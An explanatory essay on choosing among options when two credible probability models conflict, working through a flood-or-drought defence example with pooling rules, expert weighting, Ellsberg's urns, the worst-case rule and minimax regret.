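# How to decide when priors conflict and no option can be ruled out

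## When priors conflict and no option can be ruled out

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. Under the standard account, Bayesianism, the chooser assigns a probability to each way things might turn out, uses those probabilities to calculate each option's average value, and takes the option with the highest average. This requires a single assignment of probabilities, which sometimes nobody has. For example, two competent teams of scientists can study the same region and arrive at different probabilities of flooding. These may favour different projects, and a planner may have no reason to trust one team over the other. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have worked on this problem for decades without settling on a rule.

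### The flood-or-drought example

In his lecture slides *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2016), the decision theorist Brian Hill gives a simple example in which a region can build flood defences or drought defences. Flood defence is worth 100 if floods come and 0 if drought comes, and drought defence is worth 0 if floods come and 100 if drought comes. This report adds to Hill's example a mixed scheme worth 38 in either case and two climate models, one giving floods a probability of 0.3 and the other a probability of 0.8.

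A *state* is a way the world might turn out, as far as it matters to the decision. Here the states are floods and drought, and exactly one will happen. An *option* is something the planner can choose to do, and a *payoff* is a number for how good an option's result is in a given state. Each extra unit of payoff is worth the same, so the planner has no separate reason to avoid risk. The choice of defence doesn't affect the weather. A *prior* is a probability assignment that someone holds before considering the evidence at hand, and each of the two models supplies one. The *set of priors*, which much of the literature calls a credal set, contains all the probability assignments that are still reasonable given the evidence and the experts' views.

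The *expected value* of an option is the average of its payoffs, with the probabilities of one prior as the weights. If floods have probability p, then drought has probability 1 − p, and an option that pays a in floods and b in drought has the expected value

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

At p = 0.3, the expected value of flood defence is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and that of drought defence is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70. At p = 0.8, the expected values are 80 and 20. The mixed scheme yields 38 whatever happens, so its expected value is 38 for any p.

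| Option | Payoff in floods | Payoff in drought | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood defence | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Drought defence | 0 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Mixed scheme | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

An option's expected value depends on the prior, so flood defence has no single expected value until someone picks a model. Flood defence has a higher expected value than drought defence when the probability of floods is above 0.5. One model puts that probability above 0.5 and the other puts it below.

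### Ruling options out

A planner who cannot say which option is best might still be able to rule out the bad ones. The natural test is that one option beats another if its expected value is higher under every prior in the set. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019), the journal article that grew out of the same work, describes the priors as members of a committee that accepts a comparison only when all of them do. An option is *undominated* when no single other option beats it in this sense.

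At 0.3, the expected values are 70 for drought defence, 38 for the mixed scheme and 30 for flood defence. At 0.8, they are 80 for flood defence, 38 for the mixed scheme and 20 for drought defence. The order of every pair reverses, so no option is better than another under both models, and all three are undominated. This includes the mixed scheme, even though it doesn't have the highest expected value under either model.

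Adding the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.8 to the set would not change any of this. Expected value is linear in p, so an option that is better at both 0.3 and 0.8 is also better everywhere in between. If one option is better at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, neither beats the other.

The test across priors can remove options that survive a simpler test, which uses no probabilities. In the simpler test, one option dominates another *state by state* if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Troffaes (2007) gives an example in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. A plain bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. A bet with a penalty pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The plain bet does not dominate the penalty bet state by state, because the penalty bet pays more on heads.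 But the plain bet has the higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, so it is better across the whole range, though only narrowly at 0.70 (2.8 against 2.78). Troffaes's full example has six bets, none of which dominates another state by state, and the test across priors removes two of them.

Conflicting priors cause difficulty only when they fall on both sides of a point where the best option changes. If the models had given 0.6 and 0.8, flood defence would have expected values of 60 and 80, against 40 and 20 for drought defence and 38 for the mixed scheme. The planner could then build the flood defence without deciding which model to believe.

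### Where the conflict comes from

People who have seen the same data can still disagree because they started with different priors. Suppose new evidence is twice as probable if floods are coming as it is if drought is coming. Under the usual rule for updating, it doubles the odds of floods. Someone who began with a 0.3 probability of floods (odds of 3 to 7) moves to 6 to 7, or about 0.46. Someone who began at 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) moves to 8 to 1, or about 0.89. The evidence rules out the mixed scheme, because flood defence now beats it at both updated probabilities. It does not settle the choice between the two defences, because drought defence is still ahead at 0.46, by 54 to 46, but far behind at 0.89.

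Experts can also weigh the same evidence differently. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) describes an example from hurricane insurance. A 2007 assessment for a Florida commission used 972 models. Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, combines 13 models in its preferred forecast of how often hurricanes reach land. Some modellers extrapolate from the record of past landfalls, while others simulate the physics of how hurricanes form. They also disagree about whether to assume an Atlantic cycle that lasts several decades, and whether to include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans in a model of Atlantic storms.

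More data would settle some of these arguments, but little exists. The standard database of hurricanes hitting the Atlantic coast of the United States holds about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Each region has far fewer storms than modellers normally want for a reliable statistical model. Scientists also expect climate change to push the variables that drive hurricanes outside their historical range, so even a long record would be a doubtful guide.

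Thin evidence can leave a range of probabilities even when experts don't disagree. Hill (2025), in the talk *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives the example of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a best estimate of 3°C and says the true figure is likely to lie between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely to lie below 5°C (medium confidence). The panel uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. A great many probability distributions fit these statements, which give no reason to choose one over the others.

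A range can be wide because the evidence conflicts or because evidence is missing, and its width alone does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range is also wide for a coin that nobody has ever tossed, because there is no evidence about it. A planner who lacks records may benefit from collecting more, but one whose models conflict may first need to find out why they disagree.

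Choosing which priors belong in the set takes judgement. Admitting every prior that the evidence does not strictly exclude makes the set far too wide. If someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws are black, the record strictly excludes only the probabilities 0 and 1, as Hill points out. Ordinary evidence would never narrow a set that runs all the way from 0 to 1, because updating every prior in it gives results that again fill that range. Someone therefore has to draw a line, but Bradley finds that the theoretical literature gives surprisingly little guidance on where. It barely addresses even whether the size of the set should reflect the state of the evidence or the decision-maker's caution. Where the line is drawn can change the decision, since widening the set from 0.6–0.8 to 0.3–0.8 turns a clear win for flood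 defence into a case with no clear winner among the three options.

Some philosophers reject using a set of probabilities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Miriam Schoenfield's argument that evidence always supports one precise probability, and that people may fall short of it only because their ability to calculate is limited. The encyclopedia replies that her argument shows this is sometimes the cause of imprecision, but leaves open whether some evidence supports nothing more precise. The dispute may make little difference to the planner, because if there is one correct probability of floods but nobody can work it out, the two models are still all there is to go on.

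### Neither ordinary risk nor a tie

The problem arises only when the planner lacks a precise probability for floods. If the planner knew that the probability was 0.6, the outcome would still be uncertain, but flood defence would have the highest expected value, which would settle the choice. Economists call this risk, and keep the word ambiguity for cases where the probabilities themselves are unknown or only partly known. In slides, Hill sets out the flood and drought payoffs twice, dated 1946 and 2016, and asks which decision the audience would prefer to take. Hill's reason for asking, given in the article, is that statistics on past weather would support fairly precise probabilities in a world without climate change, whereas climate science cannot justify precise ones for a region's future weather. A Bayesian whose best-guess probability is the same in both worlds must make the same choice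 in both. Hill thinks it more reasonable to let the choice depend on how sure one is of the guess.

Many people do seem to treat the two situations differently. In an experiment that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many subjects prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. How much this proves is disputed. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than its reputation suggests, and the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that subjects may suspect the game is rigged, in which case a single prior could explain their choices.

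The planner is not facing a tie either. When two options tie, they are equally good, so even the smallest improvement to one makes it the better option. Suppose floods had a known probability of 0.5. Flood defence and drought defence would each be worth 50. Raising both of flood defence's payoffs by 1, to 101 in floods and 1 in drought, would increase its value to 51 and make it the better option.

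With the two models back in place, the same one-point improvement raises the expected values of flood defence from 30 and 80 to 31 and 81, while those of drought defence stay at 70 and 20. Drought defence is still far ahead at 0.3 and far behind at 0.8, so the extra point doesn't settle the choice. Flood defence would need a bonus of more than 40 points to beat drought defence under both models.

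An old objection to this distinction is that the planner must eventually build something, and whatever they build reveals a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Kaplan replies that an indifferent person has determined that two things are equally good, while an undecided person has not. With the small improvement, the two can also behave differently, because an indifferent planner would choose the flood defence for one extra point and an undecided planner might not.

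Philosophers have used the same test to argue that with some pairs of goods, neither is better and the two are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this relation incommensurability. Gustafsson (2013) objects that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, meaning there may be no fact about whether the improved item is better. This is a serious difficulty for a claim about value, but it has less force here because nobody in the flood-or-drought example disagrees about value. The payoffs all lie on one scale, and once the weather arrives everyone will agree which project was best. We can also calculate whether the improved flood defence beats drought defence under both priors, and it does not.

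### What elimination leaves over

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions where the data cannot identify the true state, reports a consensus that choices should respect dominance (in its case, state-by-state dominance). It treats the choice among undominated options as the hard part. In the flood-or-drought example, every option is undominated. To narrow the choice, the planner has to add something that the payoffs and the two models do not contain, and the proposed answers differ mainly in what they add.

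The planner could combine the two probabilities into one by a formula, which statisticians call pooling, and then maximise expected value. A more cautious planner would compare only the lowest expected value of each option, which is 30 for flood defence, 20 for drought defence and 38 for the mixed scheme, and build the mixed scheme. A permissive rule accepts any undominated option, though a stricter version accepts only those that are best under at least one prior. A planner who favours the default, meaning what happens if the region adopts nothing new, would keep it until the evidence for a change was strong enough. The planner could also pass the decision to another decision-maker, usually a person. Or an adviser could report which options survive and where the models' predictions differ, without recommending an option. Similarly, the language models in *Credal Large Language Models for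 Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) commit to an answer when only one candidate survives and otherwise present all the survivors.

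## Combining the priors into one probability

A planner who combines the two models' probabilities into one can use the standard method and choose the option with the highest expected value. This settles every choice except exact ties.

### Savage's argument for a single probability

The statistician Leonard Savage published the argument in 1954. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to infer the value someone places on each result from their preferences among gambles with known odds. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes how Savage derived the values and the probabilities together, without needing known odds. He listed several conditions, or axioms, that a rational person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them all chooses as if they were maximising expected value under one probability assignment.

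Two of the axioms matter most here. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The *sure-thing principle* requires them to ignore any state in which both options pay the same. The subjects in Ellsberg's experiment who preferred red to blue, but "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", broke this principle. The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same payout on yellow added to both, so the preference should not reverse.

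Completeness forces the planner to a single probability of floods. Suppose someone offers a guaranteed payoff in place of flood defence. Under both models, a guaranteed 20 is worse than flood defence and a guaranteed 90 is better, but between 30 and 80 the models disagree. A planner with complete preferences must still switch from flood defence to the guaranteed payoff somewhere in that range, and the switching point gives their probability of floods. A planner who switches at 55 values flood defence at 55, which is its expected value when the probability of floods is 0.55.

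An old practical argument for completeness is that whatever the planner builds reveals a preference. Building flood defence implies a probability of floods of at least 0.5, and building drought defence implies one of at most 0.5. If the choice implies some weighting of the models anyway, it seems better to set the weights openly, so that others can criticise them. The mixed scheme is an exception, because no probability makes it the best option. Its expected value is 38, while one of the two defences always has an expected value of at least 50, whatever the probability of floods. A defender of Savage's axioms would count this as a reason not to build the mixed scheme.

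But a single choice fits a wide range of probabilities, and the person who makes it may not believe any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, even someone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms could have beliefs that differ from the probabilities his theorem assigns them, although the simplest explanation of their choices is that their beliefs match those probabilities.

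The axioms also leave open which probability to use. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, give the example of someone who breaks none of the axioms but starts out certain that smoking is harmless and therefore stays certain whatever the evidence. A planner could likewise satisfy the axioms with any flood probability, so even if Savage is right that the planner should have one number, the planner needs some other reason to choose 0.55 over 0.45. Defenders of a single prior also cite simulations in which it does better, and arguments that keeping several can lead to sure losses, but critics dispute both.

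### Linear and geometric pooling

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the linear pool and the geometric (or logarithmic) pool as the two most common pooling formulas. Both give each expert a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average. If the 0.3 model has weight w, the pooled probability of floods is

w × 0.3 + (1 − w) × 0.8.

With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.55. Flood defence then has an expected value of 55, drought defence 45 and the mixed scheme 38, so the planner builds flood defence.

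*Geometric pooling* raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. With equal weights, this means taking square roots:

floods: √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.490

drought: √(0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.374

pooled probability of floods: 0.490 / (0.490 + 0.374) ≈ 0.57.

Flood defence is again the best option, with an expected value of about 57, compared with 43 for drought defence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) equivalently describes geometric pooling as averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds.

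Different weights can reverse the decision. If w is the weight on the 0.3 model, the linear pool simplifies to 0.8 − 0.5w. This falls below 0.5 when w is above 0.6, and the planner should then build drought defence. Under geometric pooling, the decision switches when w is about 0.62.

Linear pooling can give different results depending on whether a planner updates on new evidence before or after averaging. The earlier evidence, which is twice as probable if floods are coming as if they are not, moves the models to about 0.46 and 0.89. A planner who updates both models and then averages them gets 0.68, but one who averages first and then updates gets 0.71. Richard Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this dependence on order among the objections to linear pooling. Geometric pooling gives 0.72 in either order, and statisticians call this independence from order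 external Bayesianity.

Linear pooling can also give the same answer whether you pool or update first, provided the weights change with the evidence. The evidence was more probable under the 0.8 model than under the 0.3 model, by a ratio of 1.8 to 1.3, so the 0.8 model's weight should rise from 50% to about 58%. Averaging the updated models with the new weights gives 0.71. *Combining Evidence* (2022) treats this as a sense in which linear pooling is Bayesian after all. It seems reasonable to give more weight to a model that predicted the evidence better.

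Geometric pooling has a different fault, which can be more serious for a planner. Suppose both models divide floods into river and coastal floods, and flood defence works equally well against either.

| | River floods | Coastal floods | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that puts floods at 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Model that puts floods at 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
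| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The linear pool still gives floods a total probability of 0.55, but the geometric pool now gives them 0.48, because the models differ on which kind of flood is more likely. With the geometric pool, the planner would switch to drought defence just because floods were divided into two kinds.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula with fixed weights can avoid both problems unless it gives one expert all the weight. It adds that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others objected to such tests, arguing that a pooled distribution is nobody's personal belief and need not behave like one. That argument may work for a statistician summarising a panel's views, but it is weaker for the planner, who intends to act on the pooled number as if it were a personal belief.

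The best formula may also depend on where the experts got their information. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Dietrich and List with showing that shared information supports geometric pooling, while information private to each expert supports *multiplicative* pooling, which lets separate pieces of evidence add up. If both models started from even odds and then used entirely separate data, the planner should multiply their odds: 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or a probability of about 0.63. If both teams analysed the same rainfall records, multiplying would count those records twice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that experts' evidence usually overlaps a lot, which calls for smaller weights, but also that weights adding up to 2 have done well on real-world data. Two equally weighted experts would then each get a weight of 1, which is the same as multiplying their odds.

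### Zadeh's two doctors

Multiplying can go badly wrong when the sources contradict each other. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with an example about *Dempster's rule*, a method for combining evidence from separate sources. In the simplest case, the rule pairs each hypothesis from one source with each from the other, multiplies their probabilities, discards the contradictory pairs, and rescales the rest. For the two climate models, it discards 0.62 as contradictory and leaves 0.24 for floods and 0.14 for drought. Rescaling gives floods a probability of 0.63, the same as multiplying the odds.

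*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through Zadeh's example, in which two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The doctors agree only on the tumour, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other combinations pair diagnoses that contradict each other, and their probabilities add up to 0.9999. After the rule discards them, rescaling turns 0.0001 into 1, so the combined probability of a brain tumour is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

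Equal-weight geometric pooling gives the same result, because it multiplies the doctors' probabilities and each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. Linear pooling gives meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and leaves the tumour at 0.01.

The usual defence of Dempster's rule is that it assumes reliable sources. If both doctors were right about what they ruled out, only the tumour would be left, and certainty would be correct. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes two remedies for less reliable sources. One keeps the contradictory share in the result as a measure of conflict, which here would be 0.9999. The other discounts each source before combining them. If we move 10% of each doctor's probability to "it could be any of the three", the rule gives the tumour about 1%, and meningitis and concussion about 47% each.

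*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every problem with the rule. Discounting does work in this case, but only because someone has judged how far to trust the doctors. When two doctors contradict each other almost totally, that is strong evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake. A formula that discards the contradiction and returns a diagnosis hides that evidence from whoever has to treat the patient.

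### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Past performance can show how far to trust each expert. The best-known way to use it is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Besides the questions that matter for the decision, analysts ask the experts *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For example, analysts asked a food safety panel how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

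For each seed question, an expert usually gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert judges uncertainty well. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the answers become weights:

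weight is proportional to statistical accuracy × informativeness.

*Statistical accuracy* is the probability that the true answers would fit an expert's stated chances as badly as they did, or worse, if those chances were right. Roughly speaking, an expert whose 90% ranges miss seven or more of ten true answers scores close to zero, because bad luck alone would cause this only about once in 110,000 tries. *Informativeness* is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts set the cut-off where the pool scores best. They then combine the remaining experts' probabilities by linear pooling.

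*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Cooke's weights scored higher in 32, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. When the paper set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights scored higher in 26. If the methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 42.

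The gain from Cooke's weights came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, their statistical accuracy was lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but their higher informativeness more than made up for it. The planner's models each give a probability for one event, so there is no range to narrow, and we can learn little from these tests about how much the planner would gain.

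Earlier tests gave mixed results. In a preliminary analysis of 14 studies, Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These tests left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. In their example, one expert says a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight. But leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 0.32.

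Cooke is an author of both favourable comparisons, and both judge the pools by his method's own score. However, a different measure also gives some support. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and colleagues made 75 million predictions on held-back questions in older data, and that the middle estimate from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth in 74% of them. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck by randomly swapping answers among panel members. The swapped panels did not reproduce the differences in the real ones, which is good evidence that some experts are better than others.

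Finding out which ones may take more data than most panels have. The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 seed questions each. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The questions may also be related, so that a good expert can get several wrong at once, for example if they ask about rainfall in neighbouring regions in the same unusual year. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

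Errors in the weights do the most harm when experts disagree. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the extra variance from estimating the weights of two forecasters as the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between their forecasts, so a bad weight would do no harm if the forecasters always agreed. This extra variance is why estimated weights often do worse than a simple average.

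Weighting clearly helps when there are enough seed questions and large differences in quality. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a related method to combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. With three strong models, it raised accuracy on a difficult test from 86.0% under equal weights to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%, although the best model scored 88.0% on its own.

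The planner's position is very different. Suppose the two climate models had given the same probabilities, 0.3 and 0.8, for one earlier year, and that year brought drought. The first model had given drought a probability of 0.7, and the second had given it 0.2. If the models started with equal weights, a Bayesian would now give the first model 78% of the weight. The choice switches to drought defence at 60%, so a single year of weather would be enough to change it.

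### Whether the weights are arbitrary

A planner with no track record to use can weight the models equally to avoid favouring one, but the result depends on how the planner counts them. If the team behind the 0.3 model releases two more versions that also give 0.3, equal weights over the four models put the probability of floods at 0.425, and drought defence becomes the better choice. The planner could count teams instead, but would then have to decide whether two teams that share most of their code are separate.

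Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point with two invented words, "cydophines" and "abordites". Someone who doesn't know what either word means might give a 50% probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. But they could also divide the possibilities into four: cydophines are a subclass of abordites, abordites are a subclass of cydophines, the two are entirely separate, or they are logically independent. If they give these four equal probabilities, the claim gets 25%. Ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either way of dividing the possibilities.

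Gilboa and colleagues also describe a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that might be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability that the country will have a working weapon within a year, and the government would decide differently at 90% than at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues argue that picking 90% without good grounds, just to satisfy Savage's axioms, would be irrational. They would rather give up completeness or the sure-thing principle, though they accept that this has drawbacks too and that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

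One reply is to put probabilities on the priors themselves. If the planner gives each model a 50% chance of being right, this *prior over priors* has an average of 0.55. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* that a Bayesian's average belief depends only on this average, both before and after new evidence. The planner can keep the two models separate when learning and use 0.55 when choosing.

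People seem to trust a prior less when they are less sure of it. Chan and colleagues showed subjects a grid of 100 black and white squares, for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and asked for the probability that a randomly selected square was white. The subjects then got a hint that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those who had seen the grid only briefly gave less weight to their first estimate and more to the hint, although in theory uncertainty about the prior should make no difference if the average stays the same. A Bayesian can reasonably call this a mistake, since the experiment is only evidence of how people behave.

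The more serious difficulty is justifying the weights in the prior over priors. If the planner cannot justify 0.55 as the probability of floods, it is hard to see how they could justify 50% as the probability that a particular model is right. Adding another level of probabilities raises the same problem again.

Still, the planner may not need an exact weight. Under linear pooling, the choice depends only on whether the 0.3 model deserves more than 60% of the weight. If every reasonable weight for it lies between 30% and 55%, the pooled probability of floods lies between 0.525 and 0.65. Flood defence is then the better choice throughout the range, and the objection doesn't affect the decision. If reasonable weights run from 40% to 80%, the pooled probability runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and different reasonable weights again favour different options.

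Another reply is that it can be rational to hold one probability even when the evidence does not single it out. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes friends following the same news as votes are counted in the 2020 US presidential election. Some evidence favours Joe Biden, some gives reason to distrust the forecasts, and there may be no single correct way to weigh it all. On this view, several probabilities can each be rational. That could reassure a planner who already leans towards 0.55, but it is less helpful to a public body, which has to explain to residents why it acted on 0.55 when 0.45 would have been equally rational and would have led to a different project.

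Some defenders of a single probability put the burden of proof on those who reject it. In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, Anthony DiGiovanni asked readers of an online forum why they rejected sets of priors, or the rule that permits every undominated option. One person replied that both add complexity to Bayesian reasoning without a compelling reason. Sets of priors do add complexity, since a planner must decide where the set's boundaries lie and then adopt an additional rule for choosing, neither of which a single probability requires.

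This is a good reason to use one number when the reasonable weights all lead to the same choice, as they do between 30% and 55%, but a weaker one when they don't. If, as Hill holds, a choice should depend on how sure the planner is of the probability, there is a reason for the extra complexity, because the single number 0.55 omits how sure the planner is.

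## Choosing the option with the best worst case

A planner who cannot justify any weights for the two models could compare the options' worst cases and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule selects the mixed scheme, which would not be the best choice under any single probability of floods. Much of the support for the rule comes from bets on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

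Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second holds exactly 50 of each colour. A bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred to bet on the second urn, whether the colour was red or black.

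No single prior fits these preferences. If someone would rather bet on red from the 50:50 urn, their probability of red in the unknown urn must be below 0.5. By the same reasoning, their probability of black must also be below 0.5, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Many people still preferred the known urn when only 49 of its balls were the colour they were betting on. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, so they are a poor guide to how common the pattern is. Several people who knew Savage's axioms well, including Savage himself according to Ellsberg, kept their choices even after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms, which is more telling.

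### The worst-case rule

Under the *worst-case rule*, the best option is the one whose lowest expected value across the set of priors is highest. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-maximin, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. Because expected value is linear in the probability of floods, each option's lowest value is always at one end of the range. Flood defence has a lowest value of 30, at 0.3, and drought defence has a lowest value of 20, at 0.8. The mixed scheme is worth 38 throughout, so it is the best option under this rule.

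The rule also accounts for Ellsberg's urns. A bet on the 50:50 urn is worth 50, while a bet on the unknown urn could be worth anything from 0 to 100, so the rule selects the 50:50 urn. In the urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones, it selects red over blue (lowest values of 33 and 0) and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" (67 and 33). Many subjects make the same choices. An older form of the rule, which compares only the lowest payoff in any state, cannot explain these choices because every bet pays nothing if it loses.

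Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They kept Savage's requirement that preferences be complete, but weakened another standard axiom, *independence*. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them is better. Mixing two options means letting a coin toss decide which one's payoff someone receives in each state.

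The worst-case rule breaks this requirement. It ranks flood defence above drought defence, by 30 to 20, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed half and half with flood defence. Flood defence mixed with itself is still worth 30 at worst, while drought defence mixed with flood defence gives an even chance of 100 whatever the weather, so it is worth 50 under every prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this reversal because drought defence and flood defence hedge each other, each doing well where the other does badly. Their weaker axiom requires the ranking to stay the same only when the option mixed in is a guaranteed payoff, which cannot hedge either one. A second axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

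A person's preferences satisfy these axioms, together with some standard conditions, exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected value over some set of priors. The theorem derives that set from the person's preferences, so it gives the planner no more reason to use the range from 0.3 to 0.8 than Savage's theorem gives for using 0.55.

Troffaes points out that the rule is the best strategy against an opponent who picks the prior that hurts you most. The climate is not such an opponent, so following the rule can look paranoid. Ellsberg's answer to this kind of complaint is that cautious people may doubt their best estimate, without expecting the worst, and want an option that will still do reasonably well if the estimate is wrong.

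The rule does not fully describe even how people who dislike unknown odds choose. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) discusses an example by the economist Mark Machina. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. One bet pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. Another pays 100 on red or blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. The lowest possible expected value of each bet is 50, so the rule treats them as equal. But people tend to prefer the second bet, which depends on only one unknown ratio.

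### Minimax regret

A planner can also be cautious about missed opportunities. An option's *regret* under a prior is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option under the same prior. *Minimax regret*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler credit to Savage's 1954 book, chooses the option whose largest regret across the priors is smallest. Regret is measured against drought defence, worth 70, under the 0.3 prior, and against flood defence, worth 80, under the 0.8 prior.

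| Option | Lowest expected value | Regret at 0.3 | Regret at 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood defence | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Drought defence | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed scheme | 38 | 32 | 42 | 42 |

Minimax regret narrowly favours flood defence, so the two cautious rules disagree. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts in full the 42 points that the mixed scheme gives up if the 0.8 model is right.

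The result depends on measuring regret prior by prior. In the version Ellsberg discusses, regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff in the state that occurs. Flood defence then has a regret of 0 in floods and 100 in drought, which averages 70 when the probability of floods is 0.3. The largest average regrets are 70 for flood defence, 80 for drought defence and 62 for the mixed scheme, so the mixed scheme is again the best choice. This version compares the planner with someone who knows the weather in advance, whereas the prior-by-prior version compares the planner with someone who knows which model to trust. The second comparison seems fairer when models disagree, but the planner doesn't have to use either.

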